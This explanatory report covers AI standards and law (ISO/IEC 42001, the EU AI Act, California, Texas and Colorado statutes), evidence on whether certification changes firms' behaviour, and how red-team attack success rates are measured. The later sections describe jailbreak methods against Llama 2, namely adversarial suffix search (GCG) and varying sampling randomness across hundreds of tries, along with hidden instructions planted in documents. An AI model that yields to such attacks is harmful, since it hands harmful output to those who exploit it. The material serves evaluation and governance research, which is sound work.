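Insurers use standards to help estimate how likely a loss is and how large it could be. A supplier that has only documented its own test plan gives them little evidence of either. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* treats ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework as foundations for more specific schemes. These include STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance, and AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a private firm that insures AI agents.

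The approach has some promise because an insurer loses money if it trusts a bad test. But the paper proposes an insurance market, so it is weak evidence of what ordinary policies require today. A scheme's owner may also profit from selling both certification and insurance. An insurer that pays claims from its own funds has more reason to keep the tests strict than a firm that sells only certificates.

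### The presumption of conformity, step by step

The European Union has the most elaborate way of giving a voluntary standard legal effect. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a summary of the law, gives software for sorting job applications as an example of a high-risk system.

1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a formal request, as it did for high-risk systems in May 2023.
2. JTC 21 writes the text, and the national standards bodies vote on it.
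3. The Commission checks the result against the Act. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Until then the standard has no special legal effect, even if shops are already selling it.
4. The software company follows the standard. Authorities then have to presume that its product meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.
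5. The presumption can fail. If an inspector finds that the software breaks the law anyway, the company can't defend itself with the standard alone.

The presumption in the fourth step covers only the subject of the standard, so a standard on quality management creates no presumption about accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. Suppliers of remote biometric systems, such as face recognition, may also assess their own conformity if they have fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise they need an outside body.

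The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists only one harmonised standard as published, after the standards bodies missed two deadlines. That standard came out the same month and covers quality management systems for organisations that provide AI systems. The rest were still in development. The main rules for systems like the job-application software don't apply until 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as machinery follow on 2 August 2028. Companies can use the new standard to prepare, but none has yet had to rely on it to show an inspector that it complies with those rules.

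A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 does not create a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act, although buyers may well think it does. iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) records that Slovenia's standards institute published the text in 2026 with the European prefix EN. But a European standard becomes harmonised only if it supports a Commission request, and it creates the presumption only once the Official Journal cites it. ISO/IEC 42001 also helps an organisation manage AI in light of its own objectives, while the European quality standard is meant to help suppliers meet the Act.

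Red teaming could gain legal force through one of the unfinished standards. The Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses, including by poisoning training data or using inputs designed to fool a model. A standard for that requirement could oblige suppliers to carry out test attacks and record the results. JTC 21 could borrow from Part 7 if the ISO/IEC group finishes it in time, but would have to turn its guidance into requirements.

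### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act also allows a presumption of conformity for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and power chatbots. As of October 2026, there were no standards to base that presumption on. The Commission had not yet requested any, which is the first of the five steps.

The legal duty to test already exists, however. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must include adversarial testing and document it. No European standard exists for these protocols, so developers have to make a reasonable case that theirs qualify.

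The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills part of the gap. Independent experts drafted it in a process organised by the Commission, which received the final version in July 2025. Companies choose whether to sign. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that covers red teaming.

Under that chapter, developers choose suitable methods, such as red teaming, to evaluate a model for each systemic risk. METR (2025) turned the chapter into a template that developers can adapt. The template's part on evaluations has sections on qualified teams, adequate resources, choosing suitable evaluations and conducting them rigorously. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough.

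This is more demanding than 42001, because a developer has to evaluate the model itself and defend the quality of the evaluation. It still leaves out details that a test-method standard could supply, such as how many times to repeat an attack or how to report a model's refusals.

The Commission presents the Code as a practical compliance tool comparable to harmonised standards, but according to the European Parliament's briefing, only the standards create a presumption of conformity. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies, but the Commission can disagree without first having to overturn a presumption.

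Most developers who strongly want certainty would benefit from a standards request, though they would lose some of their freedom to choose methods. The Commission also has a reason to wait, because if it requested a standard now, the committee would have to settle on methods that testers still disagree about.

### State laws in the United States

American states have mentioned standards in three rather different ways.

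California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies most heavily to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue of more than $500 million, which must publish a safety framework describing how they approach several subjects. The first, in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but the statute does not name any specific standard.

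Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says the law requires developers to show alignment with national and international standards. The statute only requires a developer to describe its approach to incorporating standards, and OpenAI's sentence about being "informed by" ISO/IEC 42001 is probably enough to meet that requirement.

The law's stronger requirement is that developers comply with the framework they publish. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. If OpenAI wrote in its framework that it would red-team every frontier model in accordance with a particular edition of an ISO/IEC document, skipping a required step could break California law. The statute would make the standard binding only on companies that had promised to follow it, which gives developers a reason to keep their references to standards vague.

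Texas took another approach in HB 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which also took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits certain harmful uses of AI, such as intentionally developing a system to encourage people to harm themselves. Companies have a defence if they discover their own violation in one of several ways, including through testing, which expressly covers "adversarial testing or red-team testing". They can also use an internal review, but only if they substantially comply with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 could plausibly qualify as such a framework, although the law doesn't mention it.

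In Texas, a company that finds a problem by red teaming does not have to show that it followed any standard. The statute also sets no minimum amount of red teaming, so a court would have to decide whether an afternoon of adversarial prompting is enough. Both sides could cite a published method in their arguments.

Colorado's original AI Act, SB 24-205, gave standards the clearest role. A company could defend itself if it found and cured a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing, red teaming or internal review, and also complied with a recognised risk framework. The law named NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Colorado repealed and replaced the statute in 2026, as *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) notes, so a company that obtained a certificate to use the defence can no longer rely on the old clause. NIST's framework also lost federal support in January 2025, when President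 Trump rescinded the executive order that had promoted it. The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 both remained available and unchanged.

These laws differ considerably in their details. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills with the EU's law and companies' own frameworks, and finds disagreement on key definitions and scope. OpenAI uses one document to satisfy both California and the EU Code. A shared standard would appeal to a company in that position if both governments accepted it.

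### Standards in court

Standards can also matter in a lawsuit even if no statute mentions them. If a patient sues because a hospital's AI assistant left out an allergy, the court will probably have to decide whether the supplier took reasonable care, and each side may use a published standard as evidence. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) similarly describes conformance as a defensible basis for demonstrating due diligence.

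American courts do not treat common practice as a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost the barges they were towing in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner responsible, reasoning that an industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A supplier that followed Part 7 could also be held responsible if its tests left out an easy, well-known attack. A supplier might also have to explain why it had ignored Part 7.

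This effect doesn't depend on whether anyone has formally adopted the standard, and it can begin soon after publication. It is hard to measure because companies settle many cases and their lawyers' advice is private.

### The trade rule

Trade law gives governments another reason to use international standards. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a member that writes compulsory technical rules for products must base them on relevant international standards that exist or are about to be finished. The member may depart from those standards if they would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as protecting health. A rule that serves such an aim and follows an international standard is also presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

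Voluntary standards can help to defeat binding regulations. In 2002 the EU lost a case over its regulation reserving the name "sardines" for one species of fish. Peru, which exported a different species, won partly because a voluntary international food standard allowed related species to be sold under names such as "Pacific sardines".

The rule is less certain to apply to AI because the agreement covers trade in goods, and customers often use AI as an online service. A standard must also be relevant to the law in question, and a government could argue that 42001 is inappropriate for a product safety law because it sets no level of performance. Standards bodies have a similar obligation under the agreement, but they too may depart from an international standard if it is unsuitable. This leaves room for JTC 21 to write its own quality management standard.

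Part 7 probably wouldn't escape the rule by being a Technical Specification, since the agreement's definition of a standard includes documents that lack full consensus. Its timing matters more. Part 7 is still a working draft that no country has voted on, and it is not close to completion, so for now a government can write its own red-teaming rules without considering it. After publication, a trading partner could ask why those rules differ. The trade rule is likely to have its effect in such discussions, especially since a government that loses a dispute can appeal to the WTO's appeal body, which has been unable to hear cases since it lost its quorum in December 2019.

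A separate WTO agreement, the Agreement on Government Procurement, requires member governments to base the technical specifications in their larger tenders on international standards, where appropriate and where such standards exist. A ministry that wanted red-team reports from its suppliers might therefore find Part 7 the easiest document to cite, even if its own experts preferred the Japanese guide.

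### Telling reliance from citation

A reference to a standard shows reliance only if something would change without it. OpenAI could delete the sentence in its framework that mentions ISO/IEC 42001, apparently without having to change any test or threshold in the rest of the document. By contrast, a supplier to Texas agencies could lose contracts if it lost its TX-RAMP certification.

The most convincing evidence that people rely on red-teaming standards would be cases where failing to meet one had consequences. A hospital might turn down a supplier because its red-team report lacked information that a standard required, or a certifier might refuse to renew an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate because the company had planned red-team attacks but never carried them out. In Europe, an inspector might accept one company's test and reject another's under the same clause. A few such cases would be stronger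 evidence than a long list of companies that mention ISO.

Developers could provide evidence earlier by stating in a system card which edition of the document the testers used, which parts they left out and why. Readers could then check the claim and criticise poor reasons. At present, a developer can mention ISO/IEC 42001 in its framework and describe its red teaming without connecting the two.

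Another way is to ignore citations and compare what companies do with what standards contain. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards on risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) was more detailed, using 65 weighted criteria derived from risk-management standards for AI and from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. This method can identify companies that follow good practice without mentioning the source, as well as those that cite a standard but do little to follow it.

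Anthropic's practices began before ISO/IEC 42001 existed, and the company might have scored the same without the standard, so the standard's effect on its score is hard to determine. To measure such an effect, a researcher would need to compare a company's testing before and after it adopted a standard, preferably alongside a similar company that didn't.

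## Does certification change what organisations do?

Researchers have made comparisons of that kind for older certificates on pollution, quality and workplace safety, but ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for such comparisons. ISO published its environmental management standard, ISO 14001, in 1996, and two well-known studies of its effects came out in 2005, one using records from 2000 and 2001. At the same pace, studies of ISO/IEC 42001, which appeared in December 2023, would use records from 2027 and 2028 and come out around 2032. Until then, the older certificates are the best guide to what AI certification is likely to achieve.

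### Selection and effect

Suppose a hospital group finds that certified AI suppliers have half as many serious failures as uncertified ones. Preparing for the audit may have made the certified suppliers deal with risks they used to ignore, in which case certification had an effect. Or careful suppliers may have applied because the audit was easy for them, while careless ones stayed away, which researchers call selection. Selection can also make certification look useless even if it helped, because companies with bad records may seek certificates to reassure their customers.

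If only careful companies seek a certificate, buyers can use it to identify them, even if the audit doesn't change what they do. A government that made the certificate compulsory would gain only if the audit changed companies' behaviour. Compulsory certification would also make the certificate less useful to buyers, since careless companies would have to get certified too.

Randomly assigning certification would be the cleanest way to separate its effect from existing differences between companies, but companies normally decide for themselves whether to seek a certificate. Most researchers therefore use statistical methods instead, each of which depends on an assumption that is open to question.

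### Better records among certified firms

ISO 14001 resembles ISO/IEC 42001 in structure. It requires a company to review its environmental practices, write a plan, assign responsibilities and correct problems. It sets no limit on emissions, and a company can keep its certificate without showing that it breaks the law less often.

Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 American industrial facilities that count as major sources of air pollution. By December 2001, 151 of them had an ISO 14001 certificate. They measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility spent out of compliance with air pollution law. This was a good choice of outcome because government regulators, rather than the facility or its certifier, decide who is out of compliance. They estimated that certification cut the time out of compliance by about seven percentage points, or 25 days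 a year.

To deal with selection, they first estimated how likely each facility was to seek a certificate, using its size, its past violations, how often inspectors visited and other characteristics. They then compared the facilities' compliance while allowing for that likelihood. This method works best with a characteristic that affects whether a facility seeks a certificate but does not otherwise affect its compliance. They chose the facility's emissions, reasoning that American clean air rules mostly prescribe equipment and reporting, not quantities. However, a plant with high emissions may also have old equipment that breaks the rules.

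Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4 per cent of the time on average, and the others 12.5 per cent, a gap of about four days a year. Most of the estimated 25-day benefit therefore comes from the statistical corrections. Facilities with middling records were the most likely to seek a certificate, and the estimated benefit was a little smaller among those that already had perfect records.

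Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, studied pollution at more than 3,000 facilities under the same law. The certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others, even after the researchers controlled for past emissions and violations. However, Nemati, Zheng and Hu, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, list four studies that found no relationship between the standard and environmental performance. The three researchers suggest that the effect may depend on how much a facility pollutes, since some heavy polluters may seek a certificate mainly to reduce public pressure and inspections.

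*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies in California that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar companies that did not. The sample included nearly 1,000 companies, matched by their estimated chance of adopting the standard. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. According to the working paper version, those that survived also increased their sales, employment and payroll faster than non-adopters.

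Matching can only control for differences that appear in the records. Managers' ambition, for example, might not be recorded, yet it could lead them to seek a certificate and also help their company survive. Some customers also buy only from certified suppliers, so a company might grow because its certificate won it new orders, even if nothing in the factory had changed. That would be a real effect of certification, but it would not make the company's products safer.

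Workplace safety is closer to the concerns about AI. OHSAS 18001 was a standard for managing occupational health and safety, since replaced by ISO 45001. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, examined whether certified workplaces are safer. An earlier version, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*, combines certification records from some of the world's largest certifiers with injury records from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. BSI's summary of the study, *Do Management Systems Really Improve Health and Safety Performance?*, puts the benefit for certified companies at 20 per cent. BSI sells such certificates, and it extends the result "by inference" to ISO 45001, although the researchers studied the older standard. The injury records also come from employers, who may not report everything.

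Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, used an event study to compare the results of 211 certified manufacturers listed on American stock exchanges with the results expected without certification. They found better safety, sales growth, productivity and profits after certification. The gains were larger in companies with more complex operations and more closely linked production steps. If the same holds for AI, a company whose assistant connects to many other systems might gain more from certification than one that offers a simple chatbot. As with ISO 14001, however, the companies chose when to seek certification, and may have done so when they were ready to improve anyway.

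### The chemical industry's experiment

The least favourable results come from Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. In 1989 the industry's trade association made Responsible Care compulsory for its members. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company could decide how much to reduce its pollution. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress, and the association had not expelled anyone for poor results.

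King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, by following 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared the result with that of similar-sized facilities in the same part of the industry. Companies with worse records were more likely to be members. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members in one analysis. When a stricter analysis compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about whether the programme did harm, but they found no sign that it helped.

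Over the same years, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. A typical member could truthfully have said that its pollution had fallen sharply since it joined. Only the comparison with non-members showed that the programme might not have contributed to the fall. Similarly, if an AI developer's models become harder to attack after it gains a certificate, that alone won't show that certification helped, because uncertified competitors' models may be improving too.

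In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with selection more directly, using the fact that a company joins as a whole while pollution varies from plant to plant. Pressure from regulators on a company's plant in New Jersey, for instance, may lead the company to join but shouldn't by itself change how much its plant in Louisiana pollutes. This let them estimate the programme's effect on the Louisiana plant separately from that plant's own reasons for joining. Across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, they found no reduction in pollution relative to output. In some analyses, the toxicity of members' air pollution, relative to output, was 7 to 9 per cent higher than it would have been without membership. They had to use the number of employees as a rough measure of output, and they assumed that cleaner technology at one plant doesn't make it cheaper to clean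 up another.

The same researchers reported a more favourable result on accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which found that the programme improved safety. The results may differ because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A voluntary code may work better when a company already has its own reasons to follow it.

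These results concern a programme in which members assessed themselves. In 2005 the association made outside certification compulsory, so researchers could test what auditors added. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used records from 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010. They compared the change in accidents at members' facilities after 2005 with the change at other facilities, to account for industry-wide trends. The difference was not statistically significant. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit, but it does not support the idea that adding an auditor is enough to make a weak programme effective.

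### Certificates without the practice

Averages hide large differences between certified companies. The management researcher Olivier Boiral studied nine organisations with ISO 14001 certificates and found that many had adopted the standard partly as a ceremony, with documents that had little to do with employees' daily work. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann compared facilities that held the same certificate and found that those that had put the standard into practice thoroughly had better environmental results than those that had done so poorly.

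Two suppliers certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could easily differ in how much the standard affects their work. One supplier's engineers might use the required risk assessment to decide which attacks to try on a hospital's AI assistant, while the other supplier hires a consultant to fill in a template that no engineer reads. An auditor would be more likely to notice the difference by interviewing the engineers than by reading the documents.

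### Who pays the auditor

The strongest evidence on certification comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that studied auditors rather than a standard. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there had hired private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. On paper, the auditors faced strict rules. They needed relevant degrees, had to renew their approval every two years, could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose approval for a false report.

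Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories. About half stayed with the old arrangement. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, so the factory could not withhold it.
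- Independent engineers, arriving unannounced, measured a random 20 per cent of the readings again.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate received more money.

The researchers also checked how honest auditors were under the old system by sending engineers to factories that still chose their own auditors. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke and that 73 per cent were just under it. The engineers found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a full set of measurements at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors had probably not taken all the samples.

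Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution when the factory wasn't paying them. It is therefore unlikely that the trial had simply attracted better auditors.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. Duflo and colleagues connect this to how the regulator punished violations. A factory polluting at more than ten times the limit received a closure warning or lost its electricity in over 70 per cent of cases, but one slightly above the limit seldom did. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

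A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group increased the estimate. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction in pollution was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The trial lasted only two years, and auditors might have found ways around the new system later. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say which one mattered most, although reported pollution jumped when the bonuses for accuracy began. They put the cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit at about $7,300, but warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

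### The PIP breast implants

Companies can also mislead auditors. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved material. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system, as European law required before the implants could be sold. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, which gave the company time to hide the evidence. French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had put the implants into hundreds of thousands of women around the world. A French court convicted the company's founder in 2013.

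TÜV Rheinland did not test the implants or check the company's purchase records, which might have exposed the silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to test devices, check purchase records or make unannounced visits, but had to act if they saw evidence that a product might not comply. The EU's newer medical device rules require unannounced audits at least once every five years.

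An AI supplier could change its product much more easily than PIP did, and without breaking any law. The supplier of a hospital's summarising assistant might pass its audit in January and replace the underlying model with a cheaper one in March. The supplier's policies and risk register would look the same, but the assistant might miss penicillin allergies more often. An auditor would have to compare the model in use with the one in the test records to detect the change.

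### How AI certification compares

The older cases point to several conditions under which certification worked, and AI certification meets only some of them.

Auditors need a rule to measure against. In Gujarat, the law limited particles to 150 milligrams per cubic metre of air, and a second person could check a reading by measuring the same chimney. ISO 14001 sets no such limit, but regulators in the United States could judge certified facilities against clean air law. For most AI products no law sets a limit, and ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the choice to the supplier, so a supplier could make its audit easier to pass by choosing a lenient limit.

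The EU's AI Act may fill part of this gap once its main rules on high-risk systems apply. If the unfinished European standards contain measurable requirements, researchers could study AI certificates much as Potoski and Prakash studied ISO 14001, by comparing how often certified and uncertified companies break the rules.

Auditors shouldn't depend on the companies they audit. Suppliers choose and pay the firms that certify them to ISO/IEC 42001, as factories did under the old system in Gujarat. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers, concentrates on competence, which Gujarat's auditors did not lack. It doesn't follow that AI auditors write false reports, because large certifiers have valuable reputations to protect and Gujarat's audit market was unusually weak. But Duflo and colleagues believe that the conflict of interest exists in every market where clients hire their own auditors.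 A buyer can at least ask how many days the audit took, since a price too low to cover the work is a warning sign.

Someone should check the auditor's results. Accreditation bodies may watch a certifier's auditors at work, which helps, but an auditor who knows an assessor is present will probably be more careful than usual. In Gujarat, engineers repeated the pollution measurements after the auditor had left. A similar check could be cheaper for AI than for factories. An independent team could take a random fifth of the red-team reports that certified suppliers had shown their auditors and repeat the attacks on the same version of each system. The team would have to allow for random variation in the system's answers, just as the Gujarat researchers had to allow for daily changes in pollution.

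**Failing to meet a standard should have consequences.** The dirtiest factories in Gujarat risked losing their electricity, while members of Responsible Care risked little. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another. The institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. A company that loses its AI certificate might lose a few customers. Frontier developers would risk much more under Amodei's proposed law.

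**Certification is more likely to change what a company does if the company has something to gain.** An assistant that invents test results embarrasses its supplier and drives customers away, so the supplier has reason to use a good risk process to prevent this. It has less reason to prevent harm to strangers, such as when a criminal uses its chatbot to write convincing messages that defraud other companies' customers. If the contrast between accidents and pollution in the chemical industry carries over, certification will do more to prevent invented test results than fraud.

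Certification may do more for organisations that don't know the rules than for those unwilling to follow them. Potoski and Prakash suggest that some facilities break the law because they don't know what it requires, and that a management system helps them notice. Many organisations now buying AI, such as hospitals and local councils, are in a similar position and might learn a lot from preparing for an audit. A frontier developer with a large safety team probably has less to learn from a list of 38 controls.

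### Limits of the comparison

Certification could be more or less effective for AI suppliers than for factories. A chemical plant uses much the same equipment for years, whereas a supplier may update its model several times between annual audits. American factories had to report their toxic emissions to the government, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members without asking either for data. Nobody collects comparable figures on AI failures from every supplier. A factory's pollution is also fairly steady and measurable, while the worst harms people fear from AI may never have happened before. Certification could reduce everyday mistakes without affecting those worst harms.

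There are also few frontier developers, so a study of them could not include thousands of facilities. King and Lenox thought the small number of companies was one reason self-regulation worked in nuclear power. But they gave weak competition between those companies as another reason, and AI developers compete intensely.

### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could run a useful trial among the many companies that build products on other firms' models. They could recruit 350 that want ISO/IEC 42001 certification, offer to pay for it, and choose by lottery which half starts immediately and which half waits 18 months. Because every company in the trial would want the certificate, a difference between the halves would be unlikely to come from selection.

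Before the lottery and again 18 months later, an independent red team would attack each company's product through an ordinary customer account. It would use the same attacks and criteria for success each time, without knowing which companies had been certified. The outcome would be the percentage of attacks that succeed. Suppose this averages 12 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 points between companies. Using the usual statistical test, a trial with about 175 companies in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of 3 points. Detecting a fall of 1.5 points would require four times as many companies.

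The researchers could use the same trial to test the lesson from Gujarat. Half of the companies that started immediately would choose their own certifier as usual, and the other half would be assigned one at random, paid from a central fund. If only the second group improved, the problem would be more with how companies hire auditors than with ISO/IEC 42001. The researchers would need more companies, and they would also have to measure other effects, such as whether the products had started refusing reasonable requests.

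A study of frontier developers would have to be smaller. Where a certificate covers only some of a company's products, outside testers could attack both the certified and the uncertified ones before and after the audit. The company might have chosen its best products for certification, but the tests before the audit would show how much better those products already were. Before starting, the testers would need the company's permission to publish bad results as well as good ones.

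## Does a shared procedure make red-team results comparable?

Suppose two red teams test the same hospital assistant with the same 500 hidden instructions. One team tries each instruction once, finds that 10 work, and reports an attack success rate of 2 per cent. The other team tries each instruction ten times and counts it as a success if it works at least once, so it will probably find about 91 successes and report 18 per cent. Both figures are correct, but a buyer who saw the two reports could easily think they were about different products.

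### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 2 per cent, that is about 18 per cent for ten tries and 64 per cent for 50.

The formula gives the right answer only if every instruction has the same chance of working and no try affects another. The table shows what happens when the chances are unequal. All three imaginary assistants would have the same attack success rate if each instruction were tried only once.

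| How the assistant's weakness is spread | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every instruction works 2 per cent of the time | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| One instruction in ten works 20 per cent of the time, and the rest never work | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| One instruction in fifty always works, and the rest never work | 2% | 2% | 2% |

A team therefore can't convert a single-try average into a ten-try rate, or the reverse, unless it knows how often each instruction worked. The formula gives an upper limit as long as the tries don't affect one another.

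Tries often affect one another. If the assistant runs with almost no randomness, ten tries produce nearly the same reply, and the team learns little more than it would from one. If the system blocks accounts that send suspicious requests, later tries are less likely to succeed. A tester who rewords the instruction after each refusal raises the chance of success, possibly above what the formula predicts.

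The right number of tries depends on how many the attacker would get. Someone who plants an instruction in a single referral letter may get one chance, whereas a customer of a pharmacy's chatbot can try a hundred times in an afternoon.

### Unequal comparisons in published research

Researchers make the same mistake as the buyer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparisons of attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. Part of the trouble is that "attack success rate" suggests the share of attempts that worked, but many studies report the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt worked.

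One of their examples is a comparison by Huang and colleagues of two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 model. One attack, GCG, searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request, and it succeeded on 31 per cent of requests. Huang and colleagues' own attack left the request alone and varied the settings that control the randomness of the model's replies, and it succeeded on 89 per cent. However, the GCG figure came from one reply per request, while the new attack generated 392 replies per request, eight at each of 49 settings, and a scoring program picked the most promising one. Even a request with a 1 per cent chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries about 98 per cent of the time.

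Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment to find out how much the settings mattered. The single-try success rate stayed at around 20 per cent except at the most random settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the replies became more random. Many requests had become less likely to work, but others had gone from almost no chance to a small one, which was enough for more of them to succeed at least once over 49 tries. This is the difference between the bottom and top rows of the table above.

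Chouldechova and colleagues also checked a large study by Chu and colleagues, which gave 17 attack methods about 50 tries per request and compared them with a single try of the plain request. When Chouldechova's team sent each plain request 50 times to a version of Llama 2, with the randomness turned up, 83 per cent succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88 per cent, and many had stayed below 60. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different judges, but it suggests that much of the attacks' apparent effectiveness came from repeated tries.

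Llama 2 is an old model, but the arithmetic applies to any system whose replies vary.

### Prompts, definitions of harm and judges

Two teams that agree on the number of tries can still get different figures because they use different prompts. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, and the models complied with 31 to 52 per cent of them at the first, undisguised attempt. In some categories the figure was above 80 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one of the requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps and another asked how the paid subscriptions of adult websites work. Of the ten requests about politics, they judged that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that answers harmless questions gets a bad score on such a test.

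The definition of harm matters just as much when the requests are sound. A chatbot may warn the user that something is illegal and then explain how to do it. One team may count this response as a refusal because of the warning, and another may count it as a successful attack.

Red teams then have to apply the definition to thousands of replies, and they increasingly use another AI model to do this. The AI judge misses some successful attacks and flags some harmless replies, so the measured success rate is the judge's detection rate times the true success rate, plus its false-alarm rate times the share of attacks that failed.

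Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems. The judge correctly classifies 80 per cent of the replies from each system, yet the measured success rate is 60 per cent for the first and 46 per cent for the second. This happens if the judge catches 90 per cent of the real successes against the first system and wrongly flags 30 per cent of its harmless replies, while the figures for the second are 76 and 16 per cent. Using the same judge for both systems doesn't prevent the problem. Researchers have found that automatic judges repeatedly mistook a harmless habit of Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, for compliance, but rarely did so with other models.

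False alarms distort results most when real successes are rare. If the true success rate is 2 per cent and the judge catches 90 per cent of successes but also flags 5 per cent of harmless replies, the team will report a rate of 6.7 per cent, and nearly three-quarters of the reported successes will be false. The distortion grows when the team repeats each instruction. With 50 tries per instruction, a judge that flags 1 harmless reply in 100 would report at least one success for about 40 per cent of instructions, even if the assistant never fails.

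Teams can correct for this by having people mark a random sample of each system's replies and using it to estimate the judge's two error rates. They then subtract the false-alarm rate from the reported rate and divide the result by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. For the system with the reported rate of 60 per cent, that is 30 divided by 60, which gives the true rate of 50 per cent.

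### Joint tests by government institutes

Government AI institutes have tried to reproduce one another's results since 2024. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the American, British and Singaporean institutes report on a first exercise in October and November 2024. All three tested Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks, and their technical staff met every week.

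On a set of school maths problems, Singapore's team measured 89.9 per cent accuracy, Britain's 94.8 and America's 96.4. The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that their programs extracted the final answer from the text in different ways and set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2.

The gap on a reading test was larger, and the teams could not remove it by fixing code. The British team got 73.3 out of 100, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the American team 82.7. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions. None of the scores was wrong, since one team had measured what the model does with basic instructions and another what it can do with careful ones.

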